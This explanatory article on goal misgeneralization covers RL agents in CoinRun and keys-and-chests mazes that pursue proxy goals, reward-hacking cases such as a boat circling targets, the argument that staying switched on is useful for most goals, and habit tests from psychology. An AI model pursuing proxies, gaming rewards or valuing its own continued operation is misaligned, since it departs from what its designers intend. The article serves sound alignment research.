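# Training AI agents in environments where a habitual means stops paying off

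## What does it mean for a habitual means to stop paying off?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent takes in its environment, it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Designers choose the reward to stand for something they want, such as reaching a coin or opening a chest. The end is whatever the agent is rewarded for.

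An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If one behaviour nearly always achieves the intended goal in training, an agent that has learned only the behaviour scores as well as one that has learned to pursue the goal. The difference shows only when the behaviour no longer achieves the goal. Researchers speak of goal misgeneralization when an agent then stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one of them, an agent ran to the far end of a video-game level and ignored the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. An obvious remedy is to train the agent in situations where the usual behaviour, the means, fails to bring the reward. The effect of this training depends on where the agent has stored the behaviour and how the behaviour was originally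 connected with the reward.

### How a key comes to be worth something

One environment Langosco and colleagues used is a maze with keys and chests. When the agent walks over a key, the key goes into its inventory. If it has a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent gets a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key. Each layout of walls, keys and chests is a level.

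The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible move in each state, where the state covers the agent's position, the contents of the maze and the keys in hand. Most training methods also discount, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next move counts as 1, on the move after that as 0.9, then as 0.81. The discounted sum of all rewards from some moment onward is the return. The value of a state is the return that a given policy $\pi$ can expect from there, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

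$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

with $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$.

Suppose the agent has just taken a key and will open a chest for a reward of 1 on its second move from now. The first move earns nothing, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent's current state is therefore worth 0.9, even though taking the key earned no reward. The state one move earlier, with the key still on the floor, is worth 0.81, because the chest's reward is discounted once more.

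The agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. After an attempt ends, it can shift each estimate partway toward the return it got. Temporal-difference learning, a very common alternative, updates after every move, shifting the estimate for the old state toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. If all estimates start at zero, the first opened chest raises only the estimate for the state directly before it. The next attempt raises the estimate for the state before that, and after enough attempts the increase reaches the state where the agent has just taken a key. From then on, taking a key gives the training algorithm a positive signal, well before any chest opens. Langosco and colleagues suggest a related reason why agents settle on keys, which is that keys turn up more often than opened chests and so make a denser target.

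### Emptying the chests

Now let somebody empty the chests. The agent takes its key, makes its two moves and gets nothing. If it updates toward the observed return $G$ at a rate of 0.1, the rule is

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(G - V), \qquad G = 0,$$

and every failure removes a tenth of whatever value is left. The estimate goes from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.73, and after ten failures it stands at 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.31. A little over a third of the key's value has survived ten disappointments in a row. Temporal-difference learning at the same rate is slower still. The first failure leaves the key's estimate exactly where it was, because the state after it still carries its old estimate of 1, and after ten failures about 0.66 remains.

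These figures assume that every chest is empty. If only one in ten is empty and the agent cannot tell which, the estimate settles near 0.81 and keys remain well worth taking. If the agent can see that a chest is empty, mazes with empty chests are separate states with their own estimates, and what it learns there may not carry over to other mazes. Old preferences can also outlast a whole stage of training. Brown and Young (2026) found this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with maze agents that learned to seek one object and then another.

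A falling estimate does not by itself change what the agent does. Some agents choose each move by comparing estimated values, and these will stop going to the key as soon as another move has a higher estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making moves more likely when the return exceeded some baseline and less likely when it fell short. They usually use an arrangement called actor-critic, in which one component (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) is the policy. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the trained actor runs without them, so the agent would still walk to the key if the critic were deleted. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent whose actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the end.

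Simply emptying the chests may discourage the agent from seeking keys only temporarily. Before the agent steps onto the key, the critic's estimate is 0.81, so an attempt that ends with nothing falls short by 0.81 and the algorithm makes the step less likely. But the estimate is falling too. Once it reaches zero, an empty chest is no longer a shortfall, and the algorithm stops discouraging the step even if the actor still heads for keys most of the time. The discouragement persists only where some other course of action earns more reward. A maze with no rewards at all is therefore poor training, since an agent that hoards keys there does no worse than any other.

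### Levels that tell the means from the end

Collecting as many keys as possible is a proxy goal for opening chests, because the two goals call for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if it can expose such a proxy, meaning that an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still earn less reward than the level allows. In the paper's running example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in the opposite corner is distinguishing, but one with the cheese halfway along the only path to the top-left corner is not, because a mouse heading for that corner picks up the cheese on its way.

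In the keys example, suppose an agent already holds one key, a single closed chest is two moves away, and a spare key lies off to the side. Going straight to the chest returns 0.9. If fetching the spare key first adds six moves, the chest opens on the eighth move and the return is 0.9⁷, about 0.48. Fetching the spare key now lowers the return, so training can reinforce going straight to the chest instead. Decorrelating training is training that includes levels like this, so that the means no longer reliably predicts reward.

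Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method assumes designers can produce distinguishing levels and train in them, though designers need not know the proxy goal beforehand. This is easy in a simulated maze but harder when the relevant feature of the world has never varied. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which learns to book restaurants for its user instead of arranging meetings where she prefers them. Including a pandemic in the training data would have exposed the difference, but somebody would have had to think of it. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with varied training. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, another safeguard is needed, such as an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert.

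The other assumption is that the reward is right in the distinguishing levels. A programmer might implement the coin reward as a reward for touching the right-hand wall, because the coin is always there. Nobody would notice the mistake in ordinary levels. But when the coin is moved, the agent would still be rewarded for touching the wall, so the extra levels would strengthen the habit they were meant to break. Distinguishing levels are unusual by design, and a designer is likely to have checked the reward least in unusual levels. This looks like the shakier assumption outside games, where no program can simply look up whether the agent achieved the goal.

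### Corners, spare keys and resources

How far designers can go with failing levels also depends on how the means is connected to the end. The corner of the mouse's maze does nothing to produce cheese, and is correlated with it only because of how they laid out the levels. They can break that correlation completely by scattering the cheese, without making the agent less competent, since reaching the corner is never useful in itself. The far end of the coin level is likewise only correlated with the coin.

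Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes where keys opened chests and there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key had a use. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting keys even though half were surplus. The agent should take a key only while a chest still needs one, so it would be a mistake to teach it to avoid keys altogether. Training therefore has to include levels where the means works as well as levels where it fails, and the agent must be able to observe what makes the difference.

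Results from a small grid game built by Shah and colleagues suggest that agents can learn this kind of condition. The agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, unless it carries a shield, in which case the shield and the monster are both destroyed. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters, and once no monsters were left it picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. However, the condition was easy to see, and nobody had to design the situations in which shields were useless, because longer episodes produced them.

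Money, energy, tools and continued operation are a harder case, because they help with almost any end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, restate the familiar argument that an agent cannot achieve most goals once it is switched off, so staying on is useful under a wide range of reward functions. Designers have no ready supply of levels in which such means are useless. They can build levels in which gathering more than a certain amount hinders the agent more than it helps, which treats the excess like a spare key. But decorrelating training could at best remove a desire for resources as such. It gives the agent no reason to forgo them when they are useful, since even an agent that pursued its end flawlessly would gather them then.

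### Changing the environment or changing the reward

Decorrelating training changes the levels and leaves the reward alone. An alternative is to keep the levels and penalize the agent for every key it takes, but the penalty would also apply to keys it needs. If the chest opens on the tenth move after the agent takes the key, the key is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so a penalty of 0.5 would teach the agent to leave that chest shut.

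Designers more often make the opposite mistake and reward the means, usually to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues collect examples. In a boat-racing game with rewards for hitting targets along the course, the agent drove in circles through the same targets and never finished. In a bicycle simulation that rewarded movement toward the goal, the agent circled the goal indefinitely. These agents did what they were rewarded for, so the failure is not goal misgeneralization, and more varied levels would not have fixed it. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction between incorrect feedback, which calls for a new reward, and correct feedback that leaves several goals open, which does not.

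As an estimate of value, the key's 0.9 is a forecast that falls when the chests are empty, whereas a reward of 0.9 per key would stay the same for as long as there were keys to collect. Marklund and colleagues show that even slight confusion between reward and value can lead to the worst possible result. In their example, an agent waits a long time in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and then returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the wait lasts about a hundred moves, and a faulty reward gives 1 instead of −1 in the intermediate state. A full circuit then earns the agent 21 in roughly a hundred moves, or about 0.2 per move, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per move. The agent therefore stays there, and by the true reward it loses 1 on every move, which is the worst it could do. The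 example depends on a goal that the agent can rarely revisit and an intermediate state it can occupy indefinitely, and not every environment has both.

Such a reward can arise without anyone writing it by hand. Many systems learn their reward from human choices, and people often choose things for what they lead to. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, the learning algorithm may infer that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a standard method of this kind recovers the value of each state, up to a constant, instead of the reward. An agent trained on the result would still receive reward for every key in a maze, even if all the chests were empty.

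## How can one tell whether an agent pursues an end or repeats a habit?

A rat that presses a lever for food raises the same question as an agent that walks to a key. The rat may press because it expects and wants food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. As long as the rat is hungry and the lever works, it behaves the same way in either case. For about forty years, psychologists have run experiments that separate the two explanations.

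A habit is a response that a situation triggers, whatever its present consequences. A goal-directed action depends on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action causes it, which *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls the desire criterion and the belief criterion. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart by making the outcome undesirable (outcome devaluation) or by weakening the causal link between action and outcome (contingency degradation). In both experiments, a goal-directed action should become less frequent, and a habit should continue.

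### Spoiling the food

*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes in detail an early and much-copied devaluation experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free, whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind and others ill after they ate the free kind, until the rats refused to eat it. When the lever was returned, the rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellets pressed less than those that had learned to refuse the free ones.

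All the rats had been ill and had developed an aversion to one food, so the difference came from which pellet the lever had produced. The experimenters delivered no pellets during the final test, a procedure called extinction, so no rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now brought something disgusting. A rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that the lever gave sugar and that sugar was now disgusting.

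A stored estimate of value, such as 0.9 for holding a key, summarises past returns without recording what they consisted of, so it stays at 0.9 until the agent experiences a worse return. Learning that relies on such estimates is called model-free. A model-based learner also learns what each action leads to, and uses that to work out the action's value when it chooses.

In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) looked for the connection in 90 people recruited online. Participants repeatedly chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own box, but on 30% of trials it led to the other picture's box. Either box might contain a coin. Suppose someone chooses picture A, gets B's box and finds a coin. A model-free learner will tend to choose A again because that choice was rewarded, whereas a model-based learner will tend to switch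 to B because B is more likely to lead to that box. The researchers used 200 trials to estimate how strongly each person showed each pattern.

Participants had played separate games for gold and silver coins, paying one cent per choice. The researchers then told them that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless, and stopped showing them the results of their choices. People who had learned in a more model-based way were better able to stop playing for the worthless coins. The strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference, so continuing to play for them seems to have come from too little planning.

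### Giving the food away

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as ever. The usual measure of contingency is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

Suppose a rat gets a reward with probability 0.5 in each second that it presses a lever and nothing in the other seconds, so ΔP is 0.5. If it presses in 30 seconds out of 60, it gets about 15 rewards a minute. The experimenter then adds free rewards, with probability 0.5, at the end of each second without a press. The rat's 30 presses still produce about 15 rewards, as promptly as before, and its 30 idle seconds bring about 15 more. But ΔP is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the rat would get about 30 rewards a minute however often it pressed.

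In *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, Hammond (1980) trained 57 rats to press for water. He set the probability of water for each second with a press and each second without one, so a rat could not alter either probability by pressing faster or slower. All the rats began with a high positive contingency and then moved to one that was lower, zero or negative, and their pressing declined accordingly. At zero contingency, water was equally likely whether or not a rat pressed, but a press was exactly as likely to bring water as it had been before. The decline therefore could not be extinction. If rewards simply strengthened whatever response came just before them, the presses would have been strengthened as much as ever.

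Perez and Dickinson point out a weakness in tests that add free rewards. An animal that is busy eating or drinking presses less, whatever it has understood. Balleine and Dickinson addressed this in an experiment reported in 1998. Hungry rats earned food with a probability of 0.05 per press, and the experimenters then added free food with a probability of 0.05 in every second without a press. The free food was the same as the earned food for some rats and different for others. The rats given a different food pressed more, although their free food came on the same schedule and also took time to eat. Their pressing still affected which food they got, whereas for the other rats it affected neither the kind nor the amount.

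Experimenters can also make the contingency negative. On an omission schedule, a response cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. If rewards arrive with probability 0.5 in idle seconds and never after a press, ΔP is −0.5 and the rat loses half a reward per press on average. At zero contingency, pressing wastes only effort, so a rat that understood the situation perfectly might still press now and then for something to do. The difference between zero and negative contingency matters more for an artificial agent, which usually expends no effort. At ΔP = 0 it earns the same whatever it does, so training gives it no reason to stop pressing, just as training in a maze of empty chests gives it no reason to stop collecting keys. Stopping becomes the better policy only under an omission schedule or with a small penalty for each press.

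### People who know that pressing is useless

Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, applied the method to 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 27 healthy people. People with the disorder repeat actions such as checking, though they generally recognise them as excessive. Participants could press a space bar as often as they liked for rewards of 25 pence, and pressing cost nothing. They completed twelve two-minute blocks, which the computer divided into one-second slots. After each block they rated how far pressing had caused the rewards, on a scale from −100 to 100. The table gives the share of slots in which each group pressed, for seven of the blocks.

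| Reward probability after a press | Reward probability without a press | ΔP | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 62% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 38% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 29% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 49% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 34% | 41% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 38% | 48% |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 20% | 21% |

When free rewards cut the contingency from 0.6 to 0.3, healthy people pressed far less and patients hardly changed. Vaghi and colleagues classed people as habitual if they pressed at least as much after this change as before it, and 12 patients and 2 healthy people met this criterion. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of what pressing achieved. The excess pressing emerged towards the end of each block, close to when participants gave those ratings (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2018, preprint of the study), so slow learning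 is unlikely to explain it.

Habit does not explain everything in the table, however. When the contingency fell from 0.3 to 0, patients reduced their pressing by about a third, much as healthy people did. On the omission schedule in the last row, they pressed no more than anyone else, although a habit should have persisted there too. All 22 patients with data recognised that pressing made no difference at zero contingency, and ten of them said they had kept pressing anyway, but only two gave habit as the reason. Three said they pressed just in case, and three said they were checking whether anything had changed, which is reasonable when pressing carries no penalty and the rules change every two minutes.

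### Trying to create a habit

A more direct way to validate a test is to create a habit and see whether the test detects it. This seems to work in rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) recounts that moderately trained rats work less for a devalued food, while extensively trained rats keep working for it. The same researchers tried five times to produce this effect in people and failed each time.

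In one of the five experiments, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that it was safe. If practice had created a habit, the second group should have kept pressing the pedal for the safe wrist more than the first, but longer training had no such effect. Two of the other experiments were attempts to repeat the one published study in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation, and neither reproduced that result.

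Contingency degradation has worked no better with people. *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans* describes three pre-registered experiments in which participants practised two responses for three days, one of them four times as often as the other. The experimenters then reversed the contingency, so that responding prevented the reward. The more practised response proved no more habitual than the other. This result fits equally well with a test that missed the habit, as the title implies, and with training that never created one. Three days is little practice compared with years of driving on one side of the road.

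The tests detect habits only indirectly. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues observe in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that experimenters infer a habit when they find no effect of devaluation, and a missing effect can have many causes. The subject may be confused, may not have learned which action produces which outcome, or may be exploring because rewards have stopped. The experiment may also be too small to detect a real effect. Averages can also hide habits. In a human experiment that Watson and colleagues cite, about two thirds of the participants responded almost equally for valued and devalued food, yet the group average indicated goal-directed control.

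De Wit and colleagues conclude that when compulsive patients fail devaluation tests, the cause may be weak goal-directed control rather than strong habits. Gillan and colleagues' result also suggests this. An agent's failure on such a test is therefore good evidence that the outcome does not guide its behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what drives the behaviour instead.

### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

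A habit should in theory show up in both tests, but Watson and colleagues note that most researchers have relied on devaluation alone. Vaghi and colleagues mention animal work in which the two tests gave different results. Studies of obsessive-compulsive patients show that similar behaviour can also have different causes. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that patients in a devaluation task kept responding for outcomes that no longer earned points, but they had also learned less than other people about which action led to which outcome. Vaghi and colleagues' patients, who had only one key to press, judged its effect correctly but still pressed it too much. Failing to learn what an action does probably needs a different remedy from failing to use that knowledge.

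Researchers also disagree about which kinds of training produce goal-directed behaviour. According to Perez and Dickinson, the earliest attempts to find a devaluation effect in rats all used interval schedules, and all failed. On an interval schedule, a press earns a reward only after some time has passed since the last one. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of being rewarded. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules directly, once with equal rewards per press and once with equal rewards per minute. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule, so the probability that a press is rewarded cannot explain the difference.

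Perez and Dickinson propose that the correlation between how fast an animal responds and how fast rewards arrive determines the strength of goal-directed control, with a stronger correlation producing stronger control. If one press in twenty brings a reward, 20 presses a minute bring one reward and 60 bring three. If a reward instead becomes available about once a minute, 20 presses a minute collect nearly every reward and 60 collect hardly any more. In the theory, an animal remembers its recent past as a series of short samples (twenty samples of 20 seconds each in the simulations) and compares the number of responses with the number of rewards across them.

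The theory accounts for several findings. Degrading the contingency with free rewards weakens the correlation, so goal-directed pressing declines. Long practice makes pressing steadier, which leaves little variation to reveal a correlation, and this would explain why overtrained rats become insensitive to devaluation. The theory also fits an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, whose rats had two levers, each delivering a different food on an interval schedule. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when the final test offered only one lever. While a rat works at one lever, it neither presses the other nor receives the other's food, so presses and rewards on each lever still rise and fall together.

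But correlation alone cannot explain why animals keep pressing on interval schedules, where the correlation is low. Perez and Dickinson therefore add a habit system, which grows stronger whenever a reward closely follows a response, and sum its output with that of the goal-directed system. On this view, a single press can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Devaluation then removes only part of the pressing, and classing an animal as simply goal-directed or habitual loses information.

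The evidence for the role of the correlation between response rate and reward rate is mixed. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate* (2020), people responded more on ratio schedules than on interval schedules with matched rewards. They responded equally on two kinds of interval schedule that had the same correlation but different reward probabilities. The experiment did not test whether people would stop responding once the outcome lost its value. Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. The evidence therefore better supports the correlation as an influence on how much people respond than as the source of goal-directed control.

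Researchers also disagree about whether a habit involves stored value. Many computational accounts equate habits with model-free learning, which stores a value for each action based on past reward. Watson and colleagues describe a rival proposal by Miller and colleagues, who class both model-free and model-based learning as goal-directed because both rely on value. In Miller and colleagues' model, a habit forms through repetition alone. If an agent keeps fetching keys when the chests are empty, the first account implies that each empty chest weakens the habit, while the second implies that each trip to a key strengthens it until something else makes the agent stop. Watson and colleagues find no direct experimental evidence for the second account. The actor in an actor-critic system fits neither account exactly, because it learns its tendencies from reward but doesn't use values when it acts.

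### Relearning without understanding

Subjects in a contingency-degradation experiment normally keep receiving rewards while the experimenter watches their behaviour, and this limits what the result can show. Take a model-free agent that has learned to value a press at 0.5 and a second of waiting at 0, and treat each second as a separate choice. Free rewards now arrive with probability 0.5 whenever it waits. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each result, the average estimate for waiting after $n$ waits is

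$$0.5\,(1 - 0.9^n),$$

which is about 0.33 after ten waits and 0.48 after thirty. The advantage of pressing has all but disappeared, and a small cost per press would now be enough to make the agent stop. Yet it has no representation of what causes the rewards. It has merely learned new values from new experience, and it would have failed the test with the spoiled pellets. A decline in pressing like that of Hammond's rats rules out a response so rigid that free rewards cannot affect it, but it does not establish that the animal acts on a belief about cause and effect.

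The speed of the change also gives some information. An agent that works out the consequences of its actions can change its behaviour in many situations as soon as it learns one new fact, whereas a model-free agent has to revise its estimates situation by situation. But speed is an uncertain guide, because a higher learning rate or previous practice with reversals also makes relearning faster, and a planning agent needs some experience before it can tell that the free rewards are more than a coincidence.

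Withholding feedback makes the test more decisive, which is why Adams and Dickinson delivered no pellets in their final test and Gillan and colleagues hid the coins. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can also switch off the training algorithm. Any change in behaviour must then come from what the agent observes, remembers and computes during the test, not from updates to its policy.

The situation must also be new to the agent. In the grid game of Shah and colleagues, the agent that largely ignored shields once the monsters were gone had already experienced periods without monsters in training. It may have understood what shields were for, or it may have learned a habit of collecting them only when monsters were in view. The rats in the devaluation experiment had never pressed the lever for a food that disgusted them, so they could not have stopped out of a similar conditional habit.

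Even a well-designed test shows only whether behaviour depends on the outcome the experimenter changed. An agent that keeps fetching keys after opening chests has lost all value may be acting out of habit, or it may want keys for their own sake and pursue them flexibly. To find out, an experimenter can leave the chests alone and change how keys are obtained, for instance by blocking the usual path and opening another. If the agent takes the new path instead of repeatedly walking into the barrier, it is pursuing keys rather than repeating a movement. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent kept reaching surplus keys in maze after maze, which is hard to explain as a fixed sequence of moves. It looks more like the pursuit of a wrong goal, which the psychologists' definition of habit does not cover.

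## What do agents learn when the same means always works?

The first experiments on this question used CoinRun, a video game that other researchers had built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*). A character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. Because a program generates the levels, an experimenter can train an agent on some and test it on others. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000. These results suggested training on more levels, but the program put the coin at the right-hand end of every level, so adding levels would not vary its position.

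*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) raised the theoretical worry that an agent could score well in training while pursuing something that merely accompanies the reward. Evan Hubinger then proposed a test in a maze with a fixed reward location, and Matthew Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests. A group that met through the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built both games and a modified CoinRun. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) reported the first results online in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, and a conference paper by Langosco and colleagues added more tests a year later.

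### The coin and the invisible coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the pixels on the screen, using 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random place within reach and watched the agent play without further training. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally missed the reward by running past the coin to the end of the level. This differs from an ordinary breakdown, in which an agent plays badly because it cannot make sense of the screen. Langosco and colleagues illustrated that kind of failure in a talk by changing the contrast of the agent's picture.

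jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. It ran past the coin in the same way, so the fault was not specific to one group's training.

An agent heading for the end of a level will collect some coins by accident, because it passes through many of the places where a coin might be. The number of coins it misses is therefore not enough to show how far it ignores them, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would hit an invisible coin in 40 levels out of 100. An agent that collects a visible coin in 40 levels is then ignoring it completely, and one that collects it in 60 is partly seeking it, even though it still misses 40.

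The result was less clear-cut than the videos of the agent suggest. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end missed it less often than the invisible-coin baseline implied, so seeing the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat. But the researchers counted a failure only when the agent missed the coin and reached the end, so the count would also be lower if coins in odd places led to more deaths along the way.

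### The corner and the keys

In the first maze task, the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze and in a random place in the test mazes. In the test, the agent went to the corner instead of to the cheese. Each maze had different walls, so the agent had to find a new route every time, sometimes moving down or left, and so must have learned more than to move up and right.

The agent could probably pick out the cheese. In the version of the task by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent received the maze as three separate grids, one marking the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. When they trained it only on mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner, it still learned to go to the corner.

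The keys are a different case, because a key does open a chest. *Risks from Learned Optimization* draws this distinction with causal diagrams. Some proxies bring about the end, as sweeping cleans a floor, while others only share a cause with it, as when one walk leads to both the corner and the cheese. Moving right in CoinRun is somewhere in between, because the agent must move right to reach the coin in training, but only because the designers put the coin there.

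A means that really works can mislead an agent when its usefulness changes, as happened when Langosco and colleagues switched from mazes with more chests than keys to mazes with more keys than chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 3 keys and 10 chests in the first kind of maze, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the second. In the first kind, the agent can open three chests. Another key would let it open a fourth, but another chest would add nothing, so the agent can do well by looking for keys and opening whatever chests it passes. In the second kind, an extra key is useless, and the agent needs to find the chests.

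In the test, Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

The exact goal behind this behaviour is harder to identify. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi, suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would fit many of the same episodes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the proxy as a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. They note that an agent with the right goal may pick up several keys before its first chest if a short detour now saves a longer one later. Early key collecting is therefore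 weak evidence of a wrong goal, and collecting keys that no chest can use is much stronger evidence.

How much reward an agent loses by hoarding also varies. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour of 50 moves lowers the value of the next chest by only about 5%, as long as the episode does not end first. An agent that chases the keys in its inventory display misses the chest altogether. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the test but does not formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. The omission hardly matters in CoinRun, where an agent that misses the coin earns nothing. In the keys game, the same hoarding could count as a failure or as a slight inefficiency.

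### What the value estimate and the policy each track

The actor and the critic in an actor-critic agent might each have learned the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, which estimates value, by showing it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference at any stage.

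In training, the coin is always beside the end wall, so even a perfect critic's value estimates would rise towards the wall. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, a state 500 moves from the coin is worth about 6.1 to an agent that never dies, and a state 50 moves away is worth about 9.5. The critic can estimate these values from the wall alone, and an error becomes visible only when the coin is gone and the estimate near the wall stays high.

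To test whether the policy had also learned to target the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, so an agent seeking the states its critic rated highest would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

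Training had never pushed the two components to agree about this, because no training level let the agent past the wall, so a policy that would carry on through it lost no reward. The two components also have different jobs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can choose well knowing only whether the part in front of it is defective, but to forecast its total reward it also needs to know how many parts are still to come.

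Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate networks and trained them on the family of games that includes CoinRun. The critic's network captured 35% more information about which level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the actor's captured 20% less. The actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent shared most of their image-processing network, so this result supports the explanation only indirectly.

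Inspecting the network before the test might have given false reassurance. On ordinary levels, the published CoinRun agent appeared to assign positive value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same analysis to levels with the coin moved, the effect generally disappeared. One internal feature had seemed to detect coins, but no feature did so reliably once the coin could be anywhere. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original analysis, cautioned that the agent had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels differed from its training levels in more than the coin's position. Even so, a network that responds to a coin beside a wall may not be responding to the coin itself.

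### Why a proxy is easier to learn

If two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and is the only way to turn it on. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight behave identically. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects agents for their behaviour, and both agents press the button.

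One possible explanation for what agents learn is simplicity. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the CoinRun agent learned to move right because doing so is a very simple pattern of action, and they extend this explanation to the maze. adamShimi objected that reaching the corner of a maze seems much more complicated than moving right, and this seems correct. An agent needs a route whether it is heading for the corner or the cheese, so always heading for the corner only saves it from having to look for the cheese.

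The network may also respond more readily to some features than to others. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then tested them with other objects. Of all the features, the cross shape most strongly attracted the agents trained on it, and the colour black did so least. Their agents generally followed shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents favoured colour in a similar choice, so the preference depends on details of the network and the images.

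Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys make a denser target, but their agent received no reward for keys, so keys could speed up learning only through the critic's estimates. The scarcity of keys in training may matter more, because the number of keys the agent found limited how many chests it could open.

A proxy can also save the agent some thinking. *Risks from Learned Optimization* compares this with evolution, which gave humans a direct aversion to pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Likewise, an agent that always takes keys does not have to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. The shortcut only helps if the proxy leads to the end fairly reliably, as keys did in training.

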